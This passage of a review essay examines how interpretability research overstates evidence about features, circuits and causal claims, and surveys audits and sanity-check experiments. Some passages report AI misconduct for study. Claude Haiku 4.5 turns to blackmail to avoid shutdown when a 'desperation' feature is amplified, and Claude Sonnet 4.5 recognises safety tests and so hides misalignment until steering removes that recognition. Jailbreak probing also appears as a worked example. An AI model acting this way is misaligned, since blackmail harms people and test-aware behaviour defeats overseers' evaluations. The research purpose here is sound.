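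Even the strong reading does not imply that each behaviour has exactly one correct explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the "true" one. Two accounts of a language model could differ in the same harmless way, or they could contradict each other, and calling both "mechanisms" doesn't show which is the case.

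"Feature" can mean something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, or a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues borrow terms from the philosophy of mind and call the internal part the vehicle and what it stands for the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Olah's founding paper on circuits using the word both ways. In Olah's paper, features are "connected by weights", which can be true only of something in the network, but neurons also recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are features of dogs. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) still uses "feature" for a pattern in the input data.

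Context usually makes clear which sense a writer means, but confusing the two can matter when people reason about risk. Suppose researchers find a direction that responds to text about deceit and call it the "deception feature". If the direction stays inactive during a test, a careless reader could conclude that the model deceived nobody. But a model can mislead a user without any mention of deceit.

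The other ambiguity is how much evidence is needed to call something a feature. *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), calls any subspace (a set of directions) in a model's representations a feature, and requires further evidence to show that it means anything. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to predict a concept and to causally affect whether the concept is present or expressed. A typical SAE entry, which researchers know only from the text snippets that activate it, is therefore a feature by the first definition but not yet by the second. The survey also warns that a direction can steer a model towards refusing requests even if the model represents refusal in other ways too.

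Definitions of "circuit" also vary in strength. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines circuits as parts of a network that "implement specific algorithmic functions". Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a collection of components and connections that "jointly contribute" to a behaviour. Ablation can show that components contribute, but to show that they implement an algorithm, researchers also have to establish what each part does and that the parts together produce the behaviour.

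Barez and colleagues turn some of these requirements into numbers. They measure how necessary a set of components $S$ is for a behaviour by

$$\text{Necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{\text{average performance with } S \text{ ablated}}{\text{average performance of the intact model}}.$$

In the Dallas example, zeroing one group of neurons cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. If that probability is the measure of performance, the group's necessity score on that prompt is $1 - 52.7/96.5$, or about 0.45. To test sufficiency, researchers instead replace the activations of everything outside $S$ and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Both scores are matters of degree, but "this circuit is necessary for naming capitals" sounds like a yes-or-no claim.

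The weak and strong meanings of "encodes" are especially far apart. Joshi and colleagues cite the claim that BERT, an early language model, encodes parts of speech, because a probe can identify them from its activations with more than 97% accuracy. But probes can learn to predict even random labels that have nothing to do with language. Earlier research also found that a probe's accuracy doesn't track how much the property matters to the model's own task.

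Researchers have sometimes supplied the stronger evidence later. Azaria and Mitchell, as Williams and colleagues recount, trained probes to recognise true statements and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes often detected features that merely correlated with truth in the training examples, and that a state carrying information isn't a belief unless the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and changed activations along the directions their own probes had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This experiment shows that the information affects what models do, though it doesn't prove that they have beliefs in the full sense.

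*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes a similar distinction about "faithful". An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. Asking people whether an explanation looks right tests only its plausibility. But circuit researchers often call a circuit faithful when it reproduces the full model's performance on a task, a weaker standard that the transcoder that matched a toy network's outputs while skipping a step would meet.

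Barez and colleagues use a third standard, which they call attribution faithfulness. An interpretability method gives components an importance score $a(S,x)$ on each prompt $x$. Researchers then alter the components, measure the real effect $s(S,x)$, and calculate the correlation between scores and effects. A high correlation means that the scores predict the effects of the interventions, but it doesn't confirm an explanation of the steps in between. Readers therefore learn little from a report of "high faithfulness" unless the paper names the measure.

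### Pearl's ladder and the refusal example

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. Association is about whether two things go together. Intervention is about what happens to one thing when somebody changes the other. Counterfactuals are about whether a particular past case would have turned out differently if something had been different. Evidence from a lower rung can't by itself answer a question on a higher one.

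Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a chatbot that refuses some requests. Let $h$ stand for the model's internal representation at one layer, and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. For association, researchers collect prompts, record $h$ and $y$ for each, and check whether $h$ helps to predict refusal:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y).$$

If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. The activations might only track whether a request mentions weapons, which happens to go with refusal in the prompts tested.

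For intervention, they overwrite the representation with a chosen value $\tilde h$, let the rest of the network run, and compare the refusal rate with the normal one. Pearl writes such a change with the word "do":

$$p(y \mid \text{do}(h := \tilde h)) \quad \text{compared with} \quad p(y).$$

If the rates differ, the researchers can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. They haven't shown that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

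The counterfactual question starts from one jailbreak that worked. The researchers have the prompt $x_0$, the representation $h_0$ that it produced and the harmful answer $y_0$. They look for a value $\tilde h$ that would have made the model refuse:

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = 1.$$

If they can establish this, they may say that the change would have caused a refusal on this run of the model. They can't infer anything about other prompts from this result unless they also have a causal model that connects the cases.

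Refusal rates alone can't show what would have happened to a particular jailbreak under an intervention. Suppose the intervention raises refusals from 40 in 100 prompts to 70. It may have turned 30 compliant answers into refusals, or it may have turned 50 compliant answers into refusals and 20 refusals into compliant answers. The two rates are the same in both cases.

In medicine this problem is severe, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. It is less severe for neural networks, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with only one layer's activations changed and any randomness in token sampling fixed. Joshi and colleagues set a higher standard for counterfactual claims than rerunning the model. They want a causal model that specifies what stays fixed, because overwriting a variable in one layer can also change how the rest of the network processes it. They leave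 open when the two standards give the same answer. Rerunning the model is good evidence of what this edit would have done on this prompt, but much weaker evidence of what the model would have done if it had reached the same state naturally.

The ladder and this reference's claim scale measure different things. On the ladder, a claim about a pattern is associational and a claim about an effect is interventional. Reliable detection is high on the claim scale, but it can depend on association alone, as long as the correlation holds wherever people use the probe.

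### Identification

Evidence from the right rung of the causal ladder can still fit several answers. A claim is identified when the evidence and stated assumptions leave only one answer to the question. If they leave several, those answers form what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class.

An autoencoder shows how this happens. It has an encoder $r$, which turns the model's activations $x$ into new coordinates, and a decoder $q$, which turns them back. Training reduces the error

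$$\lVert x - q(r(x)) \rVert^2.$$

For any reversible way $m$ of mixing the coordinates, we can apply $m^{-1}$ after the encoder and $m$ before the decoder without changing the error, because the two cancel. One solution might have one coordinate for speech and another for music, while an equally good solution blends the two in every coordinate. Sparsity narrows the choice, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. A low error therefore doesn't show that the coordinates stand for the model's own concepts.

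The data can also be consistent with more than one label. If the honest statements in a dataset are also the formal ones, the right label for a direction that separates them from the rest might be "honesty" or "formality". To find out which, researchers need honest statements in casual language and lies in formal language, because more data of the same kind won't distinguish the two.

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a separate paper with the same short title, lists three assumptions behind a causal claim that relies on patching: the chosen components account for all the causal routes to the behaviour, patching them does not activate other routes that are normally dormant, and the measured quantity captures the behaviour of interest. In the refusal example, counting every answer that contains "I'm sorry" as a refusal would violate the third assumption if the intervention made the model apologise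 and then help anyway. Lin and Liu sum up their argument as "Validation is not identification." A large patching effect is a validation result, but it can occur whether or not the assumptions hold.

Not every use of a representation requires identification in the strictest sense. Joshi and colleagues note that a yes-or-no classifier works even if the method has scrambled the coordinates, provided a straight boundary can still separate the cases. Steering may only require separating the group of dimensions for a concept from other groups, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements. A researcher who only wants to steer can therefore leave many questions open, but she claims more than steering requires if she describes her steering direction as the model's variable for honesty.

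One objection is that users may not care whether the answer is unique if a probe or steering vector works on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues accept this for exploration, but point out that probes and steering vectors that work on one set of prompts often fail on another. They argue that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail in deployment. This is a good reason not to rely on one benchmark, but users can rule out some of those explanations by testing the method on deliberately different data, without working out what the probe represents.

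### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, published from 2021 to 2026, to see how well wording matches evidence. The papers came from major conferences, workshops and preprints and covered the main methods, but they were not a random sample. Each claim received two grades, one for what its method could establish (the method rung) and one for what its wording asserted (the claim rung).

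| Rung | Methods placed there | Wording placed there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Probes, lists of active SAE features, pictures of attention | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

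The gap score is how many rungs a claim's wording is above its method. A claim that a model "encodes" plural nouns scored two if the evidence came from training a probe. A claim to have found "the circuit" for a task scored one if the evidence came from patching some attention heads. A claim weaker than its method could support scored zero.

One of the 186 claims had no gradable method. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%) could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The gap was one rung for 76 claims (41.1%) and two rungs for 23 (12.4%), while the remaining 86 (46.5%) had no gap. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the result. Papers that searched for circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

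Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, extracted their claims and assigned each one a rung, following a written codebook and five worked examples. Humans defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. 84% of those claims needed no correction. Most errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared, but in two cases the annotator missed that a method involved interventions.

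Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then graded all 186 claims independently. Joshi and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and set a target in advance of above 0.6. Agreement was 0.66 on what the methods could establish, but only 0.56 on what the wording claimed and 0.56 on the gap between the two. All seven models gave the wording the same grade for only 34.4% of claims. The models were also trained on much of the same literature, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement may partly reflect this.

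The headline figure depends a lot on the grader. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34.4% of claims and Mistral Large in 65.6%. Opus 4.5 found one in 41.9% when it worked from a single fixed prompt, against 53.5% in the original round, where it could search for papers and had human oversight. Joshi and colleagues describe 47% to 54% as the robust range. They get the lower figure by not counting the gaps in 12 claims where the gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the". That range reflects only one choice about how to code the claims, and the spread between models is a better guide to the uncertainty.

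The codebook also conflicts with other parts of the same paper. It treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers lists "X encodes Y" under association. By the checklist's standard, a probing paper that uses the word has no gap. The codebook counts the move from patching to "the circuit" as a one-rung gap, but an appendix classifies wrongly implying that a circuit is unique as a failure of identification, not a mismatch of rungs. The wording can still do harm, but these conflicts show that even experts writing a guide to these words used them inconsistently.

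Joshi and colleagues say the gap rate measures "surface-level interpretive risk", meaning what a reader could take away from a sentence, and ask people not to cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. Many authors may write "encodes" when they mean only "is decodable from". To capture the risk to readers, the graders ignored hedges, so "may encode" received the same grade as "encodes". One worked example is a paper that claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its methods could not strictly show this, though several groups have since replicated its findings.

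Two other worked examples are carefully worded. A paper evaluating SAEs says that they "struggle to reach" a baseline, and a paper describing probes for monitoring a deployed system says that the probes "fail to generalise". Both phrases describe how well a tool works and make no claim about what the model does internally.

### Two audits of missing assumptions

Lin and Liu examined whether papers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. One person graded ten well-known, hand-picked papers on four points. Two of the abstracts made an explicit causal claim without giving a basis for identifying it, and the other eight only implied one. In the main text, no paper had a section setting out its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Three papers offered a partial test or sensitivity analysis that could count against their assumptions, and seven offered none.

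Finally, five papers used a validation result, such as a circuit's faithfulness score, to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Three did so in part. The two that kept validation separate from causal support were mainly about how such results can mislead.

For a larger audit, two people independently graded 30 papers using only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions, regardless of which coder or rule is followed, and they call this the robust finding. But an abstract doesn't show whether a paper has such a section, so a count of zero was almost inevitable. Only the audit of ten papers, which examined the main text, bears on the question, and one person did all the grading.

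The number of papers that substituted validation for identification depended on the rule for resolving disagreements between coders. A strict rule, which took the more lenient label, gave 19 of 30 papers, while a permissive rule gave 26. The strict count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that patching researchers have learned from published work on how their method can mislead. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak because there are so few papers of each type.

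The coders agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 again means chance agreement) of 0.56 on the type of causal claim, 0.43 on validation and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. When another coder later graded the same records, agreement with the earlier verdicts on disclosure fell to 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement "strengthens rather than weakens" their case because it shows that papers don't state assumptions in a recognisable form. They may be right, but coders would also disagree if the rubric were vague or the abstracts contained too little information. High agreement that assumptions were missing would also have supported their case, so this part of the audit couldn't have counted against it.

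Lin and Liu propose a rule that papers making causal claims must disclose their assumptions. They argue that if a causal conclusion follows only under certain assumptions, readers can't evaluate it without knowing them. This argument doesn't depend on their counts, since it would hold even if most papers already listed their assumptions. They use a small, hand-picked sample to support the proposal, but say it can't show how common the problem is.

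### What the counts can and cannot prove

Both teams measured how easily a reader could come away with too strong a claim. A high count could occur even if every author meant the weak reading and every experiment was sound. The graders didn't rerun any experiments, so they could also have missed widespread errors. A paper can score no gap and still be wrong if its patching code has a bug.

Such an audit also can't show that anyone has shifted between claims, because the graders assessed each claim at a single point in time. A gap is at most a reason to check a sentence. The next step is to see whether the author, or someone citing the paper, later used the strong reading to draw a further conclusion. A developer who approves a model because a paper says the model "encodes" honesty has relied on the strong reading, whatever the authors meant.

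The audits also graded sentences without testing how people understand them. Medical researchers have looked at this more directly, because many of their studies observe patients without assigning treatments. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022), Noah Haber and colleagues reported how reviewers rated the wording of 1,170 articles from 18 prominent journals. More than half of the reviewers thought even "association", which is often used to avoid a causal claim, implied at least some causation. If an interpretability researcher replaces "encodes" with "is associated with", some readers may still take it as a causal claim.

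## Experiments that test the stronger readings

The audits couldn't show which strong readings were true, but other researchers have tested some of them. They usually work out what else would have to be true if a strong reading of a result were correct, then check whether it is.

### Good scores from random networks

A negative control is a case where a method should find nothing. For example, a chemist who doubts a test for lead can run it on distilled water. If the result is positive, the test's earlier positives are weaker evidence of lead. In interpretability, an obvious candidate for a negative control is a network with random weights, because it hasn't learned anything.

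In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on copies with random weights, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had another language model describe each feature. To score a description, they highlighted tokens in snippets of text and asked the language model which highlights matched the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

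Heap and colleagues also ran a harsher control, in which they fed the trained model fresh random numbers for every token, so that the same word got a different input each time. The scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that they do measure something. A network with random weights still treats a word the same way each time, so an SAE trained on it can find a feature that fires on "security", and the description "fires on 'security'" is correct. The pattern claim is therefore true even of the random network. But a good score can't show that the model learned a concept, since the random network learned none.

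Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In random networks, most features at every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to more varied text, and some of those still had accurate descriptions. The overlap in scores was also smaller in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs have found something of interest in a trained model, not that they find nothing of interest there.

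Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known "true" features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when every feature was equally common. An SAE can evidently reconstruct data well at almost any rate of recovery.

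They then turned to Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown, and compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some part at random values. They report in the abstract that these baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a city while leaving others alone.

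But the baseline behind the best of these figures is only partly random. Each of its feature directions starts at random and can move during training, as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. That leaves a lot of room. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost any direction worth learning is close to perpendicular to a random start. If $r$ is the start and $f$ is a perpendicular target, both of length 1, then training may reach

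$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target. Versions with a part frozen outright did worse on most tests. They scored roughly 0.57 to 0.63 on editing, and with the encoder frozen only about 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7. One of them did still tie with the trained SAE at picking out concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the tests and not of SAEs in general, and it supports that: the tests leave little room between a good dictionary and a mediocre one.

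A high score means more when researchers compare it with the right alternative. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model designed so that few of its neurons are active at once. Its neurons scored 0.866 on a similar description test, where guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary model that predicts text equally well scored 0.605, and an ordinary model with equally wide layers scored 0.667, so sparsity probably accounts for the improvement. This is good evidence that the neurons have clearer patterns. A sparse network with random weights might get part of the same score, though, so the result isn't yet evidence about what the neurons do.

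Another easy check is to retrain an SAE from a different random start and see whether the same features reappear. Individual features often don't. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) accepts this and relies instead on properties of the whole dictionary, which were nearly the same across three random starts. But a claim to have found the model's own concept of deceit requires the individual feature to reappear.

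### Lookalike features, only one of which steers

A feature can have an accurate description and still have no effect on the model's answer. Anthropic's May 2026 update on predicting which features will steer a model starts with a prompt that asks for the colour of grass. Two features both fire on "green", respond to similar text and promote similar words. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

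Goel, Kauvar and Turner looked at which later features each of the two features connects to. The one with no effect fed into features for hex codes, the strings that specify colours on web pages. If it helps produce hex codes, suppressing it should affect the answer when somebody asks for the hex value of green. When they tried this, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The stronger reading passed, and the test was fair because they hadn't used this prompt to arrive at that reading.

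They then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features in which only one steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to work. For a group of $n$ features in which Claude ranked the right one $r$-th, the score is

$$\frac{r-1}{n-1},$$

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Given only the text that activates each feature, the usual basis for a label, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes barely helped (0.446). Adding the connections to later features as well brought the score to 0.355.

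So the usual evidence for a label was hardly better than guessing for identifying the feature that mattered. But Goel and colleagues chose these groups to be hard, and ten is a small number. The result is therefore little evidence of how often labels mislead in general, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the update like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

In one of their examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 is given a test scenario in which it learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. It normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. The researchers found several features related to "desperation" and strengthened each in turn. One made Haiku resort to blackmail, and the others had no effect. That feature's connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others seemed to be about discussing it. A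 safety team that relied on labels to choose a desperation feature to monitor could easily have picked one of the others.

### Many circuits that fit

When an intervention works and researchers want to explain how the model performs the task, most people would assume there is one correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

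Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested each possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

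They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR that have different intermediate steps and searching the network for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as those steps would. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

The count of 85 circuits somewhat overstates the problem, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, so many of them may overlap heavily. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they give different accounts of what happens between input and output, and an experiment that intervenes on those steps can't distinguish between them.

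As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates, which gives some reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks allow fewer readings. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody can run this search on a large language model, so it is unclear how much of this ambiguity carries over.

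One answer is that having more than one explanation doesn't matter. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar reply from an earlier dispute, in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions work by activating routes a model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues answered that explanations found this way still let people predict and control the model. This is a good defence of an explanation that people want for prediction or control. But it supports only a claim about effects, so anyone who relies on it shouldn't also claim to have found how the model does the task.

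### Whether a head carries the operation

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined a common argument for assigning a role to an attention head. Researchers might say that a head "selects addition" because removing it damages the model's sums, a probe can read the operation from its activations, and restoring the original activations repairs the damage. Quirke added a fourth test, which copies the head's activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction. If the head carries the instruction to add, this should make the model more likely to add.

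Quirke removed five attention heads from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. This lowered the log-probability of correct answers to questions about clock times by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt tokens recovered 82% of the loss. Quirke then copied that head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209.

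In the control, where both prompts asked for the same operation, copying the activation raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.338, just as much as when the operations differed. The operation therefore can't explain the rise, and the head seems to have carried general information about the source prompt. Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads that contributed while the model processed the prompt and had passed the other three tests, but all eight failed the fourth.

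A head could still help a model add without carrying a movable instruction to do so, so a failure here is evidence only against the claim that it carries one. The method might also have been unable to detect such an instruction. Quirke checked this with positive controls, cases where the method should find something. A direction known to represent a task raised success on that task from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, as the prompts in all the head experiments did.

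Quirke also trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract, repeating the training three times from different starting points. In one run, a movable signal formed. Transferring it made the model switch operations 94% of the time, up from 4%, while the strongest random push of the same size reached 33%. No strong signal formed in the other two runs. Quirke concludes that the four kinds of evidence don't always occur together, but doesn't claim that large models contain no movable instruction. The full test covered about eight of fifteen combinations of model and question type, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

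### How much the analyst's choices matter

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit a network. In practice, a researcher runs one method with one group of settings and gets one circuit. Mahale (2026) asked in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether a second competent analyst using the same model and tool would reach the same conclusion.

The study used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and a standard task. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

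1. Mahale listed seven choices that an analyst has to make. They included how to score connections, what to put in place of removed activations, how to measure success, and how strict to be about which connections to keep. Every option came from a published implementation.
2. Before the main run, Mahale published the analysis plan and the thresholds for calling a result unstable.
3. Mahale ran every compatible combination. One of the seven scoring methods crashed each time because of a fault in the software, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the analyst's own standard, so 7,561 produced a result.
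4. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. It said whether the circuit lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few, a moderate number or many components. This gives nine possible statements.
5. Mahale compared all pairs of results and counted how often the two statements differed.

If $n_c$ of the $N$ results give statement $c$, the proportion of differing pairs is

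$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

It came to 73.2%, out of a maximum of 88.9% for nine statements. The most common statement, that the behaviour was in early layers and many components, accounted for 41.1% of the results. The next, that it was in late layers and few components, accounted for 28.5%. Mahale had decided that, even under the loosest standard, a statement would be fit to file only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agreed on it.

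No single choice explained the disagreement. Requiring the same measure of success reduced it most, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. The seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference.

Circuit size made a large difference to the results. About a third of the circuits had ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and over a quarter had ten thousand. Mahale's counts imply that at least 2,692 of the 3,107 results in the most common group came from circuits with 5,000 connections or more. The "late layers, few components" results necessarily came from small circuits. The two most common statements could both be true, though Mahale says they contradict each other, because the few strongest connections could lie in late layers while most of the weaker ones lie in early layers.

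When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs. If a regulator wants to know whether two companies would file the same document, 73% is the right figure, because analysts end up with circuits of different sizes. The 27% figure is a fairer measure of whether they disagree about where in the model the behaviour sits, and it is still high for something that people might file as a fact about a product.

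A possible reply is that different circuits may implement the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues reported cases of this in 2026. Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same examples right and found that they agreed hardly more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). This counts against the reply, but less than it seems to, because the smallest circuits got only about half the examples right, so many of them weren't good accounts of the behaviour. A researcher who required a circuit to be able to do the task would have rejected them. Mahale planned to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160m but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026.

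### Whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks

Whether a tool is useful is a separate question from whether its explanation is unique. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a safety task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They expected SAEs to do well when the wording changed, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have fewer accidental cues to rely on than one with access to all of a model's activations.

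One experiment trained probes on a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, using harmful requests hidden inside four kinds of jailbreak. It then tested the probes on other datasets, two new jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

A simple linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe on one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did worse than the same probe on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE loses information about harmful intent. These results, together with similar ones elsewhere, led the team to give basic SAE research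 a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. They asked whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has several ordinary probing methods. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, then uses it on new examples. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no consistent gain when examples were few, classes were unbalanced, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets.

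A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences that mentioned living rooms almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. On French translations it scored 0.64. The feature had detected the English words, and tests on English text alone would not have revealed this.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how easily a weak comparison can make a method look successful. When they let SAE probes use all the tokens in a prompt and ordinary probes only the last one, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets. The figure dropped to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use all the tokens too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising early results had repeatedly misled them in this way, even though they wanted SAEs to win.

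Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied to the DeepMind post that such experiments don't test what people think they test. Even an SAE that broke a model's activations perfectly into concepts might not help a probe generalise, since a linear probe already has all the information and examples of what it should find. A poor result might therefore show a limit of interpretability in general, or a badly chosen task. This logic seems right. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that their change of view rested on several failed applications and on known faults in SAEs, and that the size of the gap still suggested the SAE had missed the concept.

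The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs may be poor at acting on concepts people already know but especially good at finding ones they don't. Nanda makes the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team he leads. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets, which a probe could exploit.

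Even for discovery, a simpler method sometimes works as well. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find that, in a dataset of human and machine writing, the machine texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later showed that an ordinary probe could have found the same thing. Marks doubts that discovery is the main use of interpretability, and attributes perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value to it. He expects more from cases where nobody can collect examples that separate a good internal process from a bad one, such as whether a model is giving the answer it believes or the one it thinks people want.

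Whether the DeepMind result counts against "interpretability" depends on what the word covers. The linear probe uses the model's internal activations and detected harmful intent almost perfectly under new jailbreaks, which is closer to reliable detection than anything else in these experiments. Marks wouldn't count it as interpretability, because nobody used the probe to understand anything. A company could fairly cite the result as a success for monitoring activations, but it would be equivocating if it then claimed success in understanding them.

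### Where a stronger reading held up

Anthropic's circuit tracing is a useful case because the researchers published their success rate, which was about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey and colleagues also said that they chose their published examples from the successes, so readers can allow for that selection. The rate measures how often the researchers were satisfied with an explanation, and a satisfying explanation could still be wrong. Their follow-up interventions on the original model did confirm several individual steps.

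Interventions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how interpretability can be useful even if only a more modest claim about it is true. According to Nanda, the model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, because it had realised they were tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted one set from the other. Steering with the difference seems to have stopped the model from treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could examine its behaviour again.

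This requires only that steering has an effect, and nobody had to trace a circuit. Nanda points out that years of ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing to it. Evaluators can use the effect to test an innocent-looking result that they had reason to distrust. It wouldn't show that a steered model behaves exactly as it would with real users, because strong steering can change a model's behaviour for other reasons, and the model could still recognise a test through a mechanism that the steering doesn't affect.

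### Which steps fail, and where

| Step | Models and tasks | Where it failed | Where it held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
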